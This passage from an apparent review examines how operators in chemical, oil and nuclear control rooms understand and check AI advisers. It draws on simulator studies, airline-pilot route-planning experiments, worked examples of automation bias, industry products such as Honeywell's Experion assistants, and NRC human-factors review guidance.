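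The groups also were not asked the same questions throughout. Amazu and colleagues list separate wording for people with the adviser at two of the three points, but do not make clear whether these questions replaced the ordinary ones or were added to them. The results below are the p-values from the smaller study, matched to the questions by the stage at which the researchers asked them.

| Stage | Question about the plant | Question for people with the adviser | Scores with advice |
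|---|---|---|---|
| Handling alarms | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI system about? | Lower (p below 0.01) |
| Planning a response | Why did the alarm go off, and what will you do? | What did it suggest, and was that clear? | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| After acting | What will change in the plant now, and why? | The same question | Lower (p below 0.01) |

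The lower score while handling alarms may be partly due to the vague question about the AI system. The question asked after people acted allows a fairer comparison, because everyone had to explain what would happen next in the plant. People with advice did worse on this question, which is the experiment's best evidence that they understood less.

Even this question may have favored one group. If a researcher asked it in the twelfth minute, people with advice might have corrected the fault several minutes earlier, leaving less change to predict. A researcher would remove that problem by asking each person a fixed time after their correction and comparing their predictions with what the simulator then did.

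Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through the procedures take longer but learn more about the situation. The simulator logs offer some support, since people with advice opened fewer procedures during the pressure-control fault, though the number did not differ significantly in the other two faults. If reading procedures builds understanding, the difference in awareness between people with and without advice should be largest in the pressure-control fault, but the published SPAM scores can't test this because they combine all three faults.

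The same logs could support the opposite conclusion. In their 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues treat opening many procedures as a possible sign of poor awareness, because a confused operator may be searching for the right one. When an operator opens few procedures, the count doesn't show whether they know exactly what to do or are just following the suggestion box.

The speed results have the same weakness, because the adviser soon reached the right diagnosis and a participant could do well just by following it.

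### Awareness of the plant is not knowledge of the adviser

A score for awareness of the plant does not measure a person's mental model of the adviser. A participant could correctly predict that the tank pressure will rise without knowing where the figure of 5.6 came from or when the software would not display it. Another could understand the software but lose track of the pressure while reading the suggestion box.

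The questions for participants who had the adviser came slightly closer to testing their mental models of it. One was "Was it clear what you were expected to do and why?" But this tests whether they understood a particular suggestion, which they could do without knowing that the software might change its diagnosis in ten seconds. The answers to these questions also seem to have counted toward the overall SPAM score, so that score may mix awareness of the plant with comprehension of the advice.

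Amazu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how explainable the support was and how much they trusted its decisions. These ratings can help a designer choose between displays, but they only measure participants' opinions. A participant may rate an explanation highly because it sounds reasonable, and the wrong diagnosis of the control valve would have sounded reasonable too.

Researchers could have asked participants quite simple questions about this adviser, such as what the box would show if the learned agent proposed 7.5, or whether a diagnosis that had just appeared was likely to stay the same. They could also have asked whether the software would recognise a leak in the tank wall. Its model of the tank appears to include only failures of the nitrogen control and supply, so a participant who expected it to identify the leak would be mistaken. The training session would have been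 long enough to teach the rules behind these questions.

### Nuclear advisers tested with people

Few researchers have tested AI advisers for nuclear plants on people, and the tests have mostly measured performance and workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues had graduate students act as nuclear plant operators. The students used a system that filtered out irrelevant information and helped them find the right abnormal operating procedure. The system reduced their decision time, errors and mental workload.

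In 2022, Kang and Lee reported similar benefits in simulated emergencies for a system that guides operators through the early response. Both systems followed fixed rules. The two studies show that software can help people choose and follow procedures, but neither measured situation awareness, so they provide no evidence about whether users understood the state of the plant better or worse. The Idaho system was tested with licensed crews, but only two of them.

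Language models could give more flexible advice because they can interpret written procedures and explain recommendations in plain language, but they can also invent plausible-sounding steps. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to limit this risk in a digital nuclear control room.

In this system, one program diagnoses the event from 33 plant measurements. Another converts the written procedure into a map of the exact buttons and screens the operator needs, which restricts the language model to the real controls. A simulated operator then goes through the same steps to estimate how long they will take, and a language model assesses factors that make human error more likely. A "safety gate" combines these estimates to set how much the system may do. The system may help the operator navigate between screens if the risk is low, but if the risk is high, it may only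 suggest an action, with an explanation, and must wait for approval.

The time estimate shows how this could affect an operator. Xiao and colleagues assume that the time people need follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread of 0.28. Suppose that the simulated operator needs 60 seconds and the plant allows 90. The chance that a real operator runs out of time is then

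*1 − Φ(ln(90 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.28) = 1 − Φ(1.45) ≈ 7%*

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If the plant allowed 120 seconds, the chance would be only about 0.7 per cent. The same plant fault could therefore lead to different behaviour from the software, depending on how long it expects the operator to take.

The software's output depends on its estimate of the operator's state as well as on the condition of the plant. An operator who sees the software stop helping with navigation might therefore think that the plant has got worse, when the software has only raised its estimate of the operator's workload. That estimate may also be out of date, since assessing error factors can take up to 150 seconds.

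The study by Xiao and colleagues does not show how people would cope with this. Participants carried out reactor shutdown procedures on a simulator while the researchers recorded their screens and cursor movements. Xiao and colleagues say they recruited three graduate students, but later refer to six participants. The three hours of recordings fit six better, because each session lasted at most 40 minutes.

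Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched these recordings and that the predicted workload agreed with questionnaires. This is evidence about the simulated operator, but it comes from a very small group. They did not compare people with and without the system's advice, and they report no instance of a participant accepting or rejecting a recommendation. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim that the experiment demonstrates risk-aware guidance that preserves the human operator's authority. Testing that claim would require giving operators advice and seeing whether they felt able to refuse it.

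### A nuclear proposal still without operators

Nobody has yet tried Cho and Lee's diagnosis display with operators, but its design gives them several ways to check a diagnosis. A diagram of the plant marks the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis in red, orange and yellow, and a table shows which entry conditions for the relevant procedure the plant currently meets. Operators can select any item to see the readings behind it and their trends.

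The feature that lets operators choose among the software's candidate diagnoses deserves its own test. When an operator who doubts the top diagnosis picks another, the display updates to match. This could help a crew compare explanations, but a supervisor who arrives a minute later might mistake the operator's choice for the software's and think that the operator and the software had independently reached the same conclusion. A clear label, such as "selected by operator", would probably prevent this mistake if the supervisor noticed it.

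Cho and Lee plan to connect the display to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. All three are worth measuring, but an operator could do well on them without knowing whose diagnosis is on the screen. The researchers could check this by pausing the simulator after someone has changed the selection and asking each crew member which diagnosis the software ranks highest.

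## What operators do when the advice is wrong

If an adviser is right throughout an experiment, operators can perform perfectly just by following its advice, so researchers have to include wrong advice to find out whether operators know the adviser's limits. The adviser in the formaldehyde plant study was wrong only briefly, and neither that study nor the recent nuclear projects measured how often operators catch a wrong diagnosis.

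The question of what operators do with wrong advice is much older than AI advisory displays. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who looked for faults with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge. A few years later, an experiment with airline pilots showed in detail how experienced people can come to accept a bad recommendation.

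### Thirty pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 pilots software that helped them change an airplane's route during a flight. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each learned one of three versions of the software and then handled the same four flights, all of which ran into bad weather.

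Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route automatically at the start of each flight.

On the third flight, the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The airplane had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms were scattered across its path, some too tall to fly over. The computer suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown and merged. A route further west was safer. The program made this mistake because it treated the weather forecast as certain. This was a real limitation rather than a planted error, and Layton and colleagues chose the flight to expose it.

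| Version of the software | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the same experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* and stress that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That ratio compares four pilots with one. If the software made no difference and five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15 per cent of the time.

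The pilots' comments as they worked show that nine of the ten with an automatic suggestion worked out alternatives, so they were not simply obeying the computer. Several considered the western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on the last third of it. They then fell back on the computer's route without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

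The researchers explained to pilots that the computer's suggestion was "based on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation". This was accurate, but the route would meet those constraints only if the forecast was right. Airline pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, but to reject the suggestion on those grounds, they also had to realise that the program did not allow for forecast errors. Their choices do not show whether they were unaware of this limitation or knew about it but did not think of it at the time.

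### Why the display mattered

The first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, shows how a display can discourage people from thinking about uncertainty. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. In each of the two groups that could get suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, only two chose that route, and six chose one farther from the storms.

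Pilots who sketched a route had to choose it one leg at a time. At one point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or carry on north of the storms, so they zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and thought about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Judging the route at that scale did no harm because both routes were reasonable, but it could have led pilots to accept the poor route on the third flight.

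Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee this effect on the first flight because they had not thought enough about the uncertain forecast either. They recommend that designers work through specific scenarios and test them with users.

Some pilots who worked without suggestions also chose poor routes. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes turned south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north. On the third flight, a pilot who sketched his own route went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Another chose the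 poor eastern route without the computer's help, by picking each leg to avoid the nearest storm.

Some pilots also made what was in effect a mode error. The map could show either the current weather or a forecast for an hour ahead, and these pilots used the forecast to plan the first few minutes of the flight. They seemed not to realise which one they were viewing, although the screen showed it. Layton and colleagues conclude that a display must make its state highly conspicuous, which agrees with Javaux and Rushby's recommendation for autopilots.

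### Instruments that falsely read normal

Instruments can mislead a crew even without an adviser. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau tested this on a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory (*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, 2019). They were concerned about attacks like Stuxnet, a worm that took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while the control-room displays showed normal operation.

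The crew had two licensed operators, one acting as supervisor and the other working the controls. They faced two faults in which the reactor lost coolant. In one, two valves opened and let high-pressure coolant into a low-pressure cooling system, much like the leak in the 1994 American study. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew faced each fault once with correct indications and twice with some indicators falsely showing normal conditions. Other malfunctions came between these runs so that the operators could not tell what to expect.

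The core had enough cooling in every run, but the plant's automatic safety systems also acted, so this does not prove that the operators knew which readings were false. The operators' remarks are better evidence. They said that some indicators did not respond as they should have to the crew's actions. Before the researchers revealed the purpose of the study, the operators also said that something had been wrong with the indicators in a few runs, and joked that one "could be a cyber-attack". Another run reminded them of Three Mile Island. Adams and colleagues do not report how many false readings the operators caught or how quickly.

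The operators' one useful cross-check was therefore to compare what they had just done with how the plant appeared to respond. They lacked some others that a real crew would have. The researchers had told them to treat every indicator as digital, so they could not check an independent analogue gauge. Nobody played a field operator who could inspect the equipment, and the operators later asked for one. They also found it very difficult to manage with only two people.

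The participants said that operators follow procedures to keep the plant safe and generally leave diagnosis until the plant is stable. On the first day they had tried to work out what was wrong each time, but they later decided it was more realistic just to follow the procedures. A crew that works this way has less reason to act on a false diagnosis, but also fewer chances to notice that it is false.

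Even if this crew had caught every false reading, as many as 95 per cent of similar crews might have missed some, by the calculation used earlier for six crews. The crew's four runs do not change that figure, because the same two people did all of them. The operators' ratings of workload and of their own performance did not differ significantly between true and false indications, but the runs with true indications came first, when the operators were still having trouble finding the right panels. Adams and colleagues call this a pilot study and recommend more crews and a full day of practice beforehand.

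The simulator had no AI adviser, so the study does not show whether one would have exposed the false readings or repeated them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, as some pilots did when they took the eastern route, or to miss a problem because the machine has not reported it. An operator makes the second kind of error by ignoring a falling tank level because the advisory display shows the leak as "resolved". Fixation under stress can look similar, but people can also fixate on a colleague's explanation or their own.

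An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. If software has been right nine times out of ten, an operator with nothing else to go on should usually accept its diagnosis, and will sometimes be wrong. To detect bias, researchers need to know how people would have done without the advice. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the poor route, so the automatic suggestion accounts for perhaps three of the four poor choices in the other group.

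Rejecting advice does not prove that an operator has spotted an error. On the fourth flight, the computer recommended passing north of a storm near Dallas. A third of the pilots went south instead, because the storm was moving north-east and they wanted a wider margin. Their route used about 2 per cent more fuel and took three minutes longer, but both choices were acceptable. An experimenter who counted every rejection as a caught error would therefore misclassify these pilots' decisions.

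Layton and colleagues dislike the label "overreliance", a term closely related to automation bias, because it gives designers little guidance. Many of the pilots did check the suggestion, but on a map that hid the danger or against a single criterion. A warning to be careful might have been enough if they had accepted the suggestion without thinking. A designer can instead change the map and make it easier to compare two routes on several criteria at once.

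### A hundred events

An invented example shows how much a plant gains when its operators catch wrong advice. Suppose an adviser diagnoses 100 events and gets 90 right. Operators accept 95 per cent of its right diagnoses and reject half of its wrong ones. Whenever they reject a diagnosis, they make their own, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Advice and response | Events | Correct final diagnoses |
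|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Right, rejected | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Wrong, caught | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong, accepted | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 93.1 |

Operators working with the adviser get more diagnoses right than the adviser alone, which gets 90, and many more than the operators alone, who would get 80. But if the operators catch none of the adviser's wrong diagnoses, the total falls to 89.1. This is slightly worse than following the adviser every time, because the operators still reject some correct advice and replace part of it with mistakes.

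The example so far assumes that operators diagnose the events the adviser gets wrong as accurately as any others, which is probably too generous. A failed sensor or an unfamiliar combination of faults may mislead both the operator and the adviser, and the flight on which the computer performed poorly was also hard for pilots who planned it by themselves. If operators are right about only 40 per cent of the errors they catch, they diagnose two of those five events correctly instead of four, and the total falls to 91.1.

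To do better than they would by always following the advice, the operators need to gain back more than the 0.9 events they lose by rejecting right advice. If they are right 80 per cent of the time after catching an error, they need to catch more than 11.25 per cent of the wrong diagnoses. If they are right 40 per cent of the time, they need to catch more than 22.5 per cent.

Making operators more suspicious of all advice would achieve little. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of the wrong diagnoses but also reject 20 per cent of the right ones. Even if they are right 80 per cent of the time when they overrule the adviser, they end up with 92.8 correct diagnoses, slightly fewer than before. Operators need a mental model of the adviser so that they know when it is likely to be wrong.

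A better adviser makes this harder. If it is right in 99 events and the operators behave as they did in the table, they finish with 98.4 correct diagnoses, so their checking now causes more wrong diagnoses than it prevents. These totals treat all mistakes as equal, but one missed leak could do more damage than several unnecessary delays, so they aren't reason enough to stop checking. Still, operators will seldom see their scepticism prevent a mistake, and may gradually give it up.

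### Reasons and confidence

The pilots' experience suggests that showing operators the adviser's reasons will not help them catch errors if the reasons leave out the assumption that has failed. "No turbulence and no precipitation" described what the computer had looked for. A message such as "clear only if both storms move as forecast" would have pointed to the weakness, though Layton and colleagues did not test one. In a control room, the equivalent would be "assumes that the level sensor is working". The transparency experiments give designers some reason to try short labels of this kind.

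A confidence figure helps only if it is lower when the adviser is wrong. Suppose the adviser marks 20 of the 100 diagnoses as uncertain, and these include eight of its ten errors. Operators use their own judgement for those 20 and accept the other 80. If their own judgement is right 80 per cent of the time, they get 16 of the uncertain events right and 78 of the rest, for a total of 94. If the marks were random, the uncertain diagnoses would include only about two of the errors, and the total would be 16 + 72 = 88, which is worse than the 90 they would get by always accepting the advice. A plant would therefore have to check the confidence figures against known faults before displaying them. Faults outside the training data would be the hardest test, since the software could give wrong diagnoses with high confidence figures.

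### Asking for the operator's diagnosis first

Another remedy is to hide the adviser's diagnosis until the operator has recorded their own, so that the crew's first explanation doesn't come from the software. The pilots who had to sketch their own routes thought more about the forecast on the first flight, which gives this remedy some indirect support. But they never saw a suggestion afterwards, so we can't tell from their results what people do when their own answer differs from the computer's.

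Disagreements would be common. If the operators' mistakes were unrelated to the adviser's, then out of 100 events only the adviser would be right in 18 and only the operators in eight. In the other 74, they would both be right or both be wrong. A crew that always kept its own diagnosis would lose the benefit of the adviser's greater accuracy, and one that always deferred to the adviser would gain nothing from having diagnosed the event first. The method helps only if somebody responds to a disagreement by checking a reading that can settle it.

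It also takes time, and the two operators in the Idaho pilot study would have found the request odd, since they generally left diagnosis until the plant was stable. Asking which procedure they intended to use, and which symptoms led them to it, would better fit how they described their work.

### Letting the machine criticise the plan

A critiquing system also lets the user go first. The user proposes a decision, and the system then points out risks, suggests improvements and indicates alternatives (Hagglund, 1993, *Introducing expert critiquing systems*).

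Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested such a critiquing system on medical technologists, who had to identify antibodies in blood. Those with the system misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than those without support (p below 0.000005). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the p-value does not show how large it was. This is stronger evidence than the pilots provide for giving reasons or for diagnosing first. But the study compared criticism with no help, so it does not show that criticism works better than simply giving the answer. Identifying an antibody also differs from handling a transient, in which the plant keeps changing while the operator explains a plan to the software.

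A critic in a control room could interrupt only when it detected a conflict. At Texas City, it might have prompted the operator to explain where the incoming liquid was going, without requiring him to accept a diagnosis.

A critic may flag a correct plan as wrong, and an operator who abandons the plan as a result makes the same mistake as one who follows bad advice. It may also fail to flag a wrong plan because it has no model of the fault. The operator could easily take the absence of a warning as approval, so the display would need to distinguish "checked, no conflict found" from "unable to check".

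### Offering more than one answer

As a remedy, Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of the storm instead of a single best route. The pilot would still benefit from the computer's fast search, but would have to look at the weather to choose between the routes. The equivalent plant display would show two diagnoses that fit the readings, along with a measurement that would tell them apart.

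They also suggest that the computer could warn pilots when a route passes close to a developing storm, or leave such routes out. They tested neither idea, and warn that people might fixate on the computer's alternatives and miss a better one, or not notice that one of them is poor. In a plant, operators shown two wrong diagnoses side by side could think the search had been thorough, so they should still be able to propose their own cause and see how well the readings fit it.

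## AI advisers in working plants and the tests before use

Researchers have yet to test most of these remedies in a control room, but oil and chemical companies already use AI advisers there. The best-documented is the Experion Operations Assistant, made by the control-system supplier Honeywell. It warns operators of trouble before the ordinary alarms sound. The published figures on how well it works come from Honeywell and its customers.

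### Early warnings at a Texas refinery

TotalEnergies tried the assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter oils and solid coke. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports a talk by Frederic Robert, an engineer at the company. He said that pressure disturbances tripped a steam-driven compressor, which forced the unit to shut down and burn off gas. Operators could protect the compressor by cutting steam to less important equipment, but they usually had too little time.

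Honeywell (2025) announced in November that the assistant had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. According to Robert, all five were dips in steam pressure, and the warnings gave operators time to shed load and keep the compressor running. He had wanted 10 to 15 minutes' notice. Honeywell called the results preliminary, and Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) described the system as still in its pilot phase.

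The pilot had two other parts. One tracked the 24-hour cycle in which large drums fill with coke and are emptied, and warned supervisors when a drum fell behind. The other predicted when operators would need to blast coke out of the feed pipes with steam. The prediction was accurate, but the team tested it on only one event.

When Honeywell (2026) put the assistant on sale in March 2026, it reported an average warning of 5 to 10 minutes across its pilots, including one at Chevron. Port Arthur's 12 minutes is above that range, so warnings at some other sites were presumably shorter, though Honeywell does not give figures by site. Five minutes may be plenty for an operator who only has to close a valve. At Port Arthur, Robert now wants 15 to 25 minutes for steam losses.

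### What five forecasts can show

Honeywell's announcements do not give the number of false warnings or missed events, so nobody outside the company can tell how accurate the assistant is. The announcements also report no test of what operators understood about it.

Suppose the coking unit had exactly five pressure dips during the pilot and the assistant forecast them all. By the same reasoning as for the six crews earlier, the share of dips it would forecast in the long run could still be as low as

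*0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55*

so the refinery could not rule out that it would miss 45 per cent of future dips. If there were more than five dips, it had already missed some.

The average warning time also doesn't show how much individual warnings vary. Five warnings of 22, 16, 12, 7 and 3 minutes average 12 minutes, but two of them would give operators less time than Robert wanted.

False warnings matter because they affect how operators respond. If the assistant gave five false warnings alongside the five correct ones, operators would probably do well to act on all ten, since shedding some load costs less than a shutdown. If it gave 200 false warnings, they would soon start ignoring its warnings.

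False warnings can be hard to count in a working plant. If an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, either the action prevented the alarm or there was never going to be one. The operator may credit the software each time and come to believe that it is more accurate than it is. A refinery could count false warnings by running the software for a few months without showing its warnings to operators, then comparing them with what happened. Operators would lose the benefit of the warnings during that time, so the refinery could first test the software on old plant data that its developers had not used.

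In the pilot, Robert suggested that the forecasts of steam loss would improve if the software took account of the weather. Operators should know that it doesn't. Otherwise, they may take the lack of a warning during a thunderstorm as reassurance instead of watching the steam pressure themselves. Asking each operator one question, of the kind proposed earlier for testing mental models of an adviser, would show who knows this.

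Operators and supervisors at Port Arthur helped to shape the tools from early on, which Robert considered essential. This probably also taught them a good deal about the software. People who join later, whom Honeywell most wants to help, will not have had that experience. Oil & Gas Journal reports that the company hopes to give staff with two years' experience the insight of 20-year veterans. But these newer operators also know less about the plant, which makes it harder for them to recognise bad advice.

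### Software that acts as well as advises

In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, which includes the Operations Assistant and can also act for the operator. Honeywell demonstrated it at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi run by Borouge International, and promised to start selling it in the third quarter of that year. The company expects it to let each operator take on more responsibilities.

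Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes the system, based on a presentation by Honeywell's Colin Hams. It uses several programs, called agents, to look for different kinds of trouble. One looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but still give plausible readings, so that no alarm sounds. The system can then automatically replace a drifted reading with a calculated one. An agent of this kind might have caught the misleading level transmitter at Texas City.

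This is very close to the invented tank adviser, except that the tank adviser's estimate only appeared on a screen. If an automatic controller also used the estimate, it would add no water while the tank leaked through its wall, because the estimate would stay at 60 per cent. The operator would see a normal level and an inactive controller, just as they would if the tank were not leaking.

The drifted sensor would have misled the controller too, so replacing its reading probably helps most of the time. The danger is that the operator doesn't know the reading has been replaced. Control Global reports that the display follows the plant's existing rules for operators' screens, but doesn't report how the display marks a calculated value.

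Software that sometimes advises and sometimes acts also brings back the mode confusion that pilots experienced. If the software can only advise, "reduce feed" on the display means that the operator should reduce the feed, but if it can also act, it may already be reducing the feed. An operator who wrongly thinks the software is acting will leave the feed too high, and one who wrongly thinks it is only advising may reduce the feed a second time. The operator would eventually notice either mistake from the plant's response, but perhaps too late to correct it.

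Hams argues for more automation partly because people can actively monitor only three to five items during a startup or an upset. If he is right, operators who also had to keep track of what the software is doing would be able to monitor one fewer item in the plant.

Honeywell's software can use a language model to turn a plant's written procedures into automated instructions, but only in advance, and the plant's own experts check every situation before operators can use it. Engineers therefore have a definite list of responses, which they could teach to operators and examine with Rushby's method for finding automation surprises. The list is less help in deciding whether the software has recognised the situation correctly, because one of the agents relies on machine learning to spot anomalies. The software could therefore still give an approved response to the wrong situation.

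The list may also change. A plant can start with fixed rules and add learned models later, and Honeywell designed the platform to add new functions without altering the control system. Engineers will find this convenient, but operators may have trouble keeping up, as pilots did at the airline that ran three versions of the same flight software.

In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies (2026) announced a similar product, Forge Cognition, for buildings and industrial sites. Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. The override is a useful safeguard, provided the operator realises that the software is acting.

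### Document assistants in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have been more cautious. The AI tools that they reported using in 2026 mainly search and sort documents.

The Diablo Canyon plant in California was an early user of AI. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) describes plans for software from the company Atomic Canyon to sort through millions of documents to help the plant meet its licensing requirements. The software was also expected to help schedule maintenance.

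In August 2026, Atomic Canyon made the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to nuclear plants across the United States. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA answers questions using regulations, industry guidance and technical reports, and finds accounts of relevant past events. Companies including Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, tried these functions for six months before the launch. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) says NIVA is meant to support better-informed decisions and problem-solving.

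Neither function involves the plant's controls. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* described similar limits in 2024. Developers expected that a human would still oversee their AI systems and that the systems would have no part in safety-related functions.

NIVA may still be used closer to the control room. Atomic Canyon is developing an assistant for troubleshooting and planned to start a pilot before the end of 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides from the industry research body EPRI, lists decision support among the project's aims. The slides include a note that the screenshots show unverified output.

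An engineer might ask such an assistant why a pump has tripped, then telephone the control room with the answer. The crew would hear the diagnosis from a colleague, without a label or a confidence figure, and might not know that software had produced it. In the 1994 simulator study, several crews found a leak only after a similar telephone call, so a caller can determine what a crew believes.

National laboratories are working on more ambitious systems. Argonne National Laboratory has an AI tool for diagnosing faults in nuclear plants, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?*. Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chip company Nvidia to demonstrate an AI-driven autonomous reactor, as POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports. These are all American projects, and practice in China, South Korea and France may differ.

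### The NRC's human-factors review

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually known as NUREG-0711, sets out the NRC's standard process for reviewing how well a control room suits the people who work in it. NRC staff use it when a company applies for a construction permit, an operating licence, certification of a standard design or an amendment to its licence.

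The review has twelve elements. The first nine cover how the company manages its human-factors programme, lessons from earlier plants, and operators' tasks, staffing, displays, procedures and training. The last three cover checking and validating the design, implementing it, and monitoring how people perform afterwards.

A companion document, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), covers the displays and controls themselves. The latest edition (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) has separate sections on alarms, computer-based procedures, automation systems and degraded conditions, and a new section on how the displays and controls work together to support the crew. An AI adviser could fall under several of these sections, since it may give early warnings, name a fault and open a procedure.

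The term "degraded conditions" has to be read broadly if it is to include an adviser's mistakes. O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, in another report for the NRC, point out that the failure or degradation of digital systems, including those that diagnose faults, could affect operators and so the safety of the plant. Reviewers would also need to ask how crews cope with wrong diagnoses from an adviser that is working normally.

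### Testing the whole system with crews

The most demanding test is integrated system validation, in which crews run the finished design through simulated events. John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory calls it a key part of the NRC's review in workshop material from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021). The validation uses performance tests to decide whether the hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation.

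Pedro Trueba Alonso, of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom, describes how the company runs validation tests in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017). Observers who know in advance what will happen record who did what, when, and with which information and procedures, then interview the crew afterwards. They use these records to assess the crew's main tasks, use of the displays, teamwork, communication, workload and situation awareness.

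None of this necessarily tests the operators' mental model of an adviser. Integrated system validation is defined in terms of performance, not understanding. Trueba Alonso's criteria include awareness of the situation as a whole, but not knowledge of how the software works. A crew could wrongly believe that the adviser can diagnose two leaks at once and still pass if no test included two leaks.

A validation team could close this gap without a new kind of test. If one of the simulated events includes wrong advice, a crew that misunderstands the adviser may perform badly, which would give the observers a reason to ask the crew about the adviser's data and limits in the interviews.

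Questions that interrupt the simulation are better suited to earlier tests. Trueba Alonso accepts freezing the simulator in research, but wants realistic, uninterrupted scenarios when a company is seeking approval for a design. Early testing also helps because integrated system validation comes near the end of a project, and he warns that major problems are very difficult to fix by then. Designers can easily add the word "estimated" to a display while they are still working on it, but a few weeks before startup the same change could require new procedures, more training and another round of tests.

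An adviser might not go through the full validation. According to Trueba Alonso, there is little guidance on when a change to an existing plant requires it. The decision may depend on the size of the change, how much it alters the operators' work, and whether it affects safety systems. He criticises the practice of validating only changes to safety systems, because other changes can also make operators perform worse. An adviser, for example, could lead a crew to the wrong procedure without being connected to any safety equipment.

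Similar arguments may arise over new reactors. The NRC's interim guidance, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, directs human-factors reviewers to the features that matter most for safety and are likely to make it harder for people to act correctly. A company could argue that its adviser is an optional aid and needs only a light review. A reviewer could reply that a wrong diagnosis makes it harder to act correctly during a transient, when the operator's actions matter most.

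Validation also takes place before operators have used the adviser for long, so it can't reveal the effects of habit or later software updates. Human performance monitoring, the twelfth element of NUREG-0711, would be the natural place to look for those effects.

### What regulators have said about AI

The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence" on its website, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term covers the same technologies as before, so it does not imply that a plant's software has become more capable.

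Much of the regulators' recent work concerns their own use of AI. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on software that analyses text, such as reports of events at nuclear plants. Earlier, in September 2024, it published principles for AI in nuclear applications with the British and Canadian regulators.

The NRC has also examined whether its rules can deal with AI at the plants it regulates. A report published in October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 guides, and found them "generally sufficient", though some needed clarification. According to Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, the report identified possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. One is that testing programmes before a plant starts operating may leave out AI. Training and human factors engineering are listed under "miscellaneous".

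The report recommended guidance on systematic testing for rare events, among other subjects. Such tests could cover an adviser's hidden states. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the report found the existing guides adequate for AI software with a safety-related role, though some additional guidance may be needed.

Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, reported what a working group thought the agency should do next. The group considered nine options and put new regulations and making no changes among the less desirable. It preferred guidance, starting with specific uses such as online monitoring, with each part of the agency choosing the form that suited it.

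Dennis also observed that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an assessment is complete. The same difficulty applies to assessing how well operators understand an adviser. A company could submit good results on speed, workload and situation awareness, and neither it nor the reviewer might notice that nobody had asked the operators when the software was likely to be wrong.
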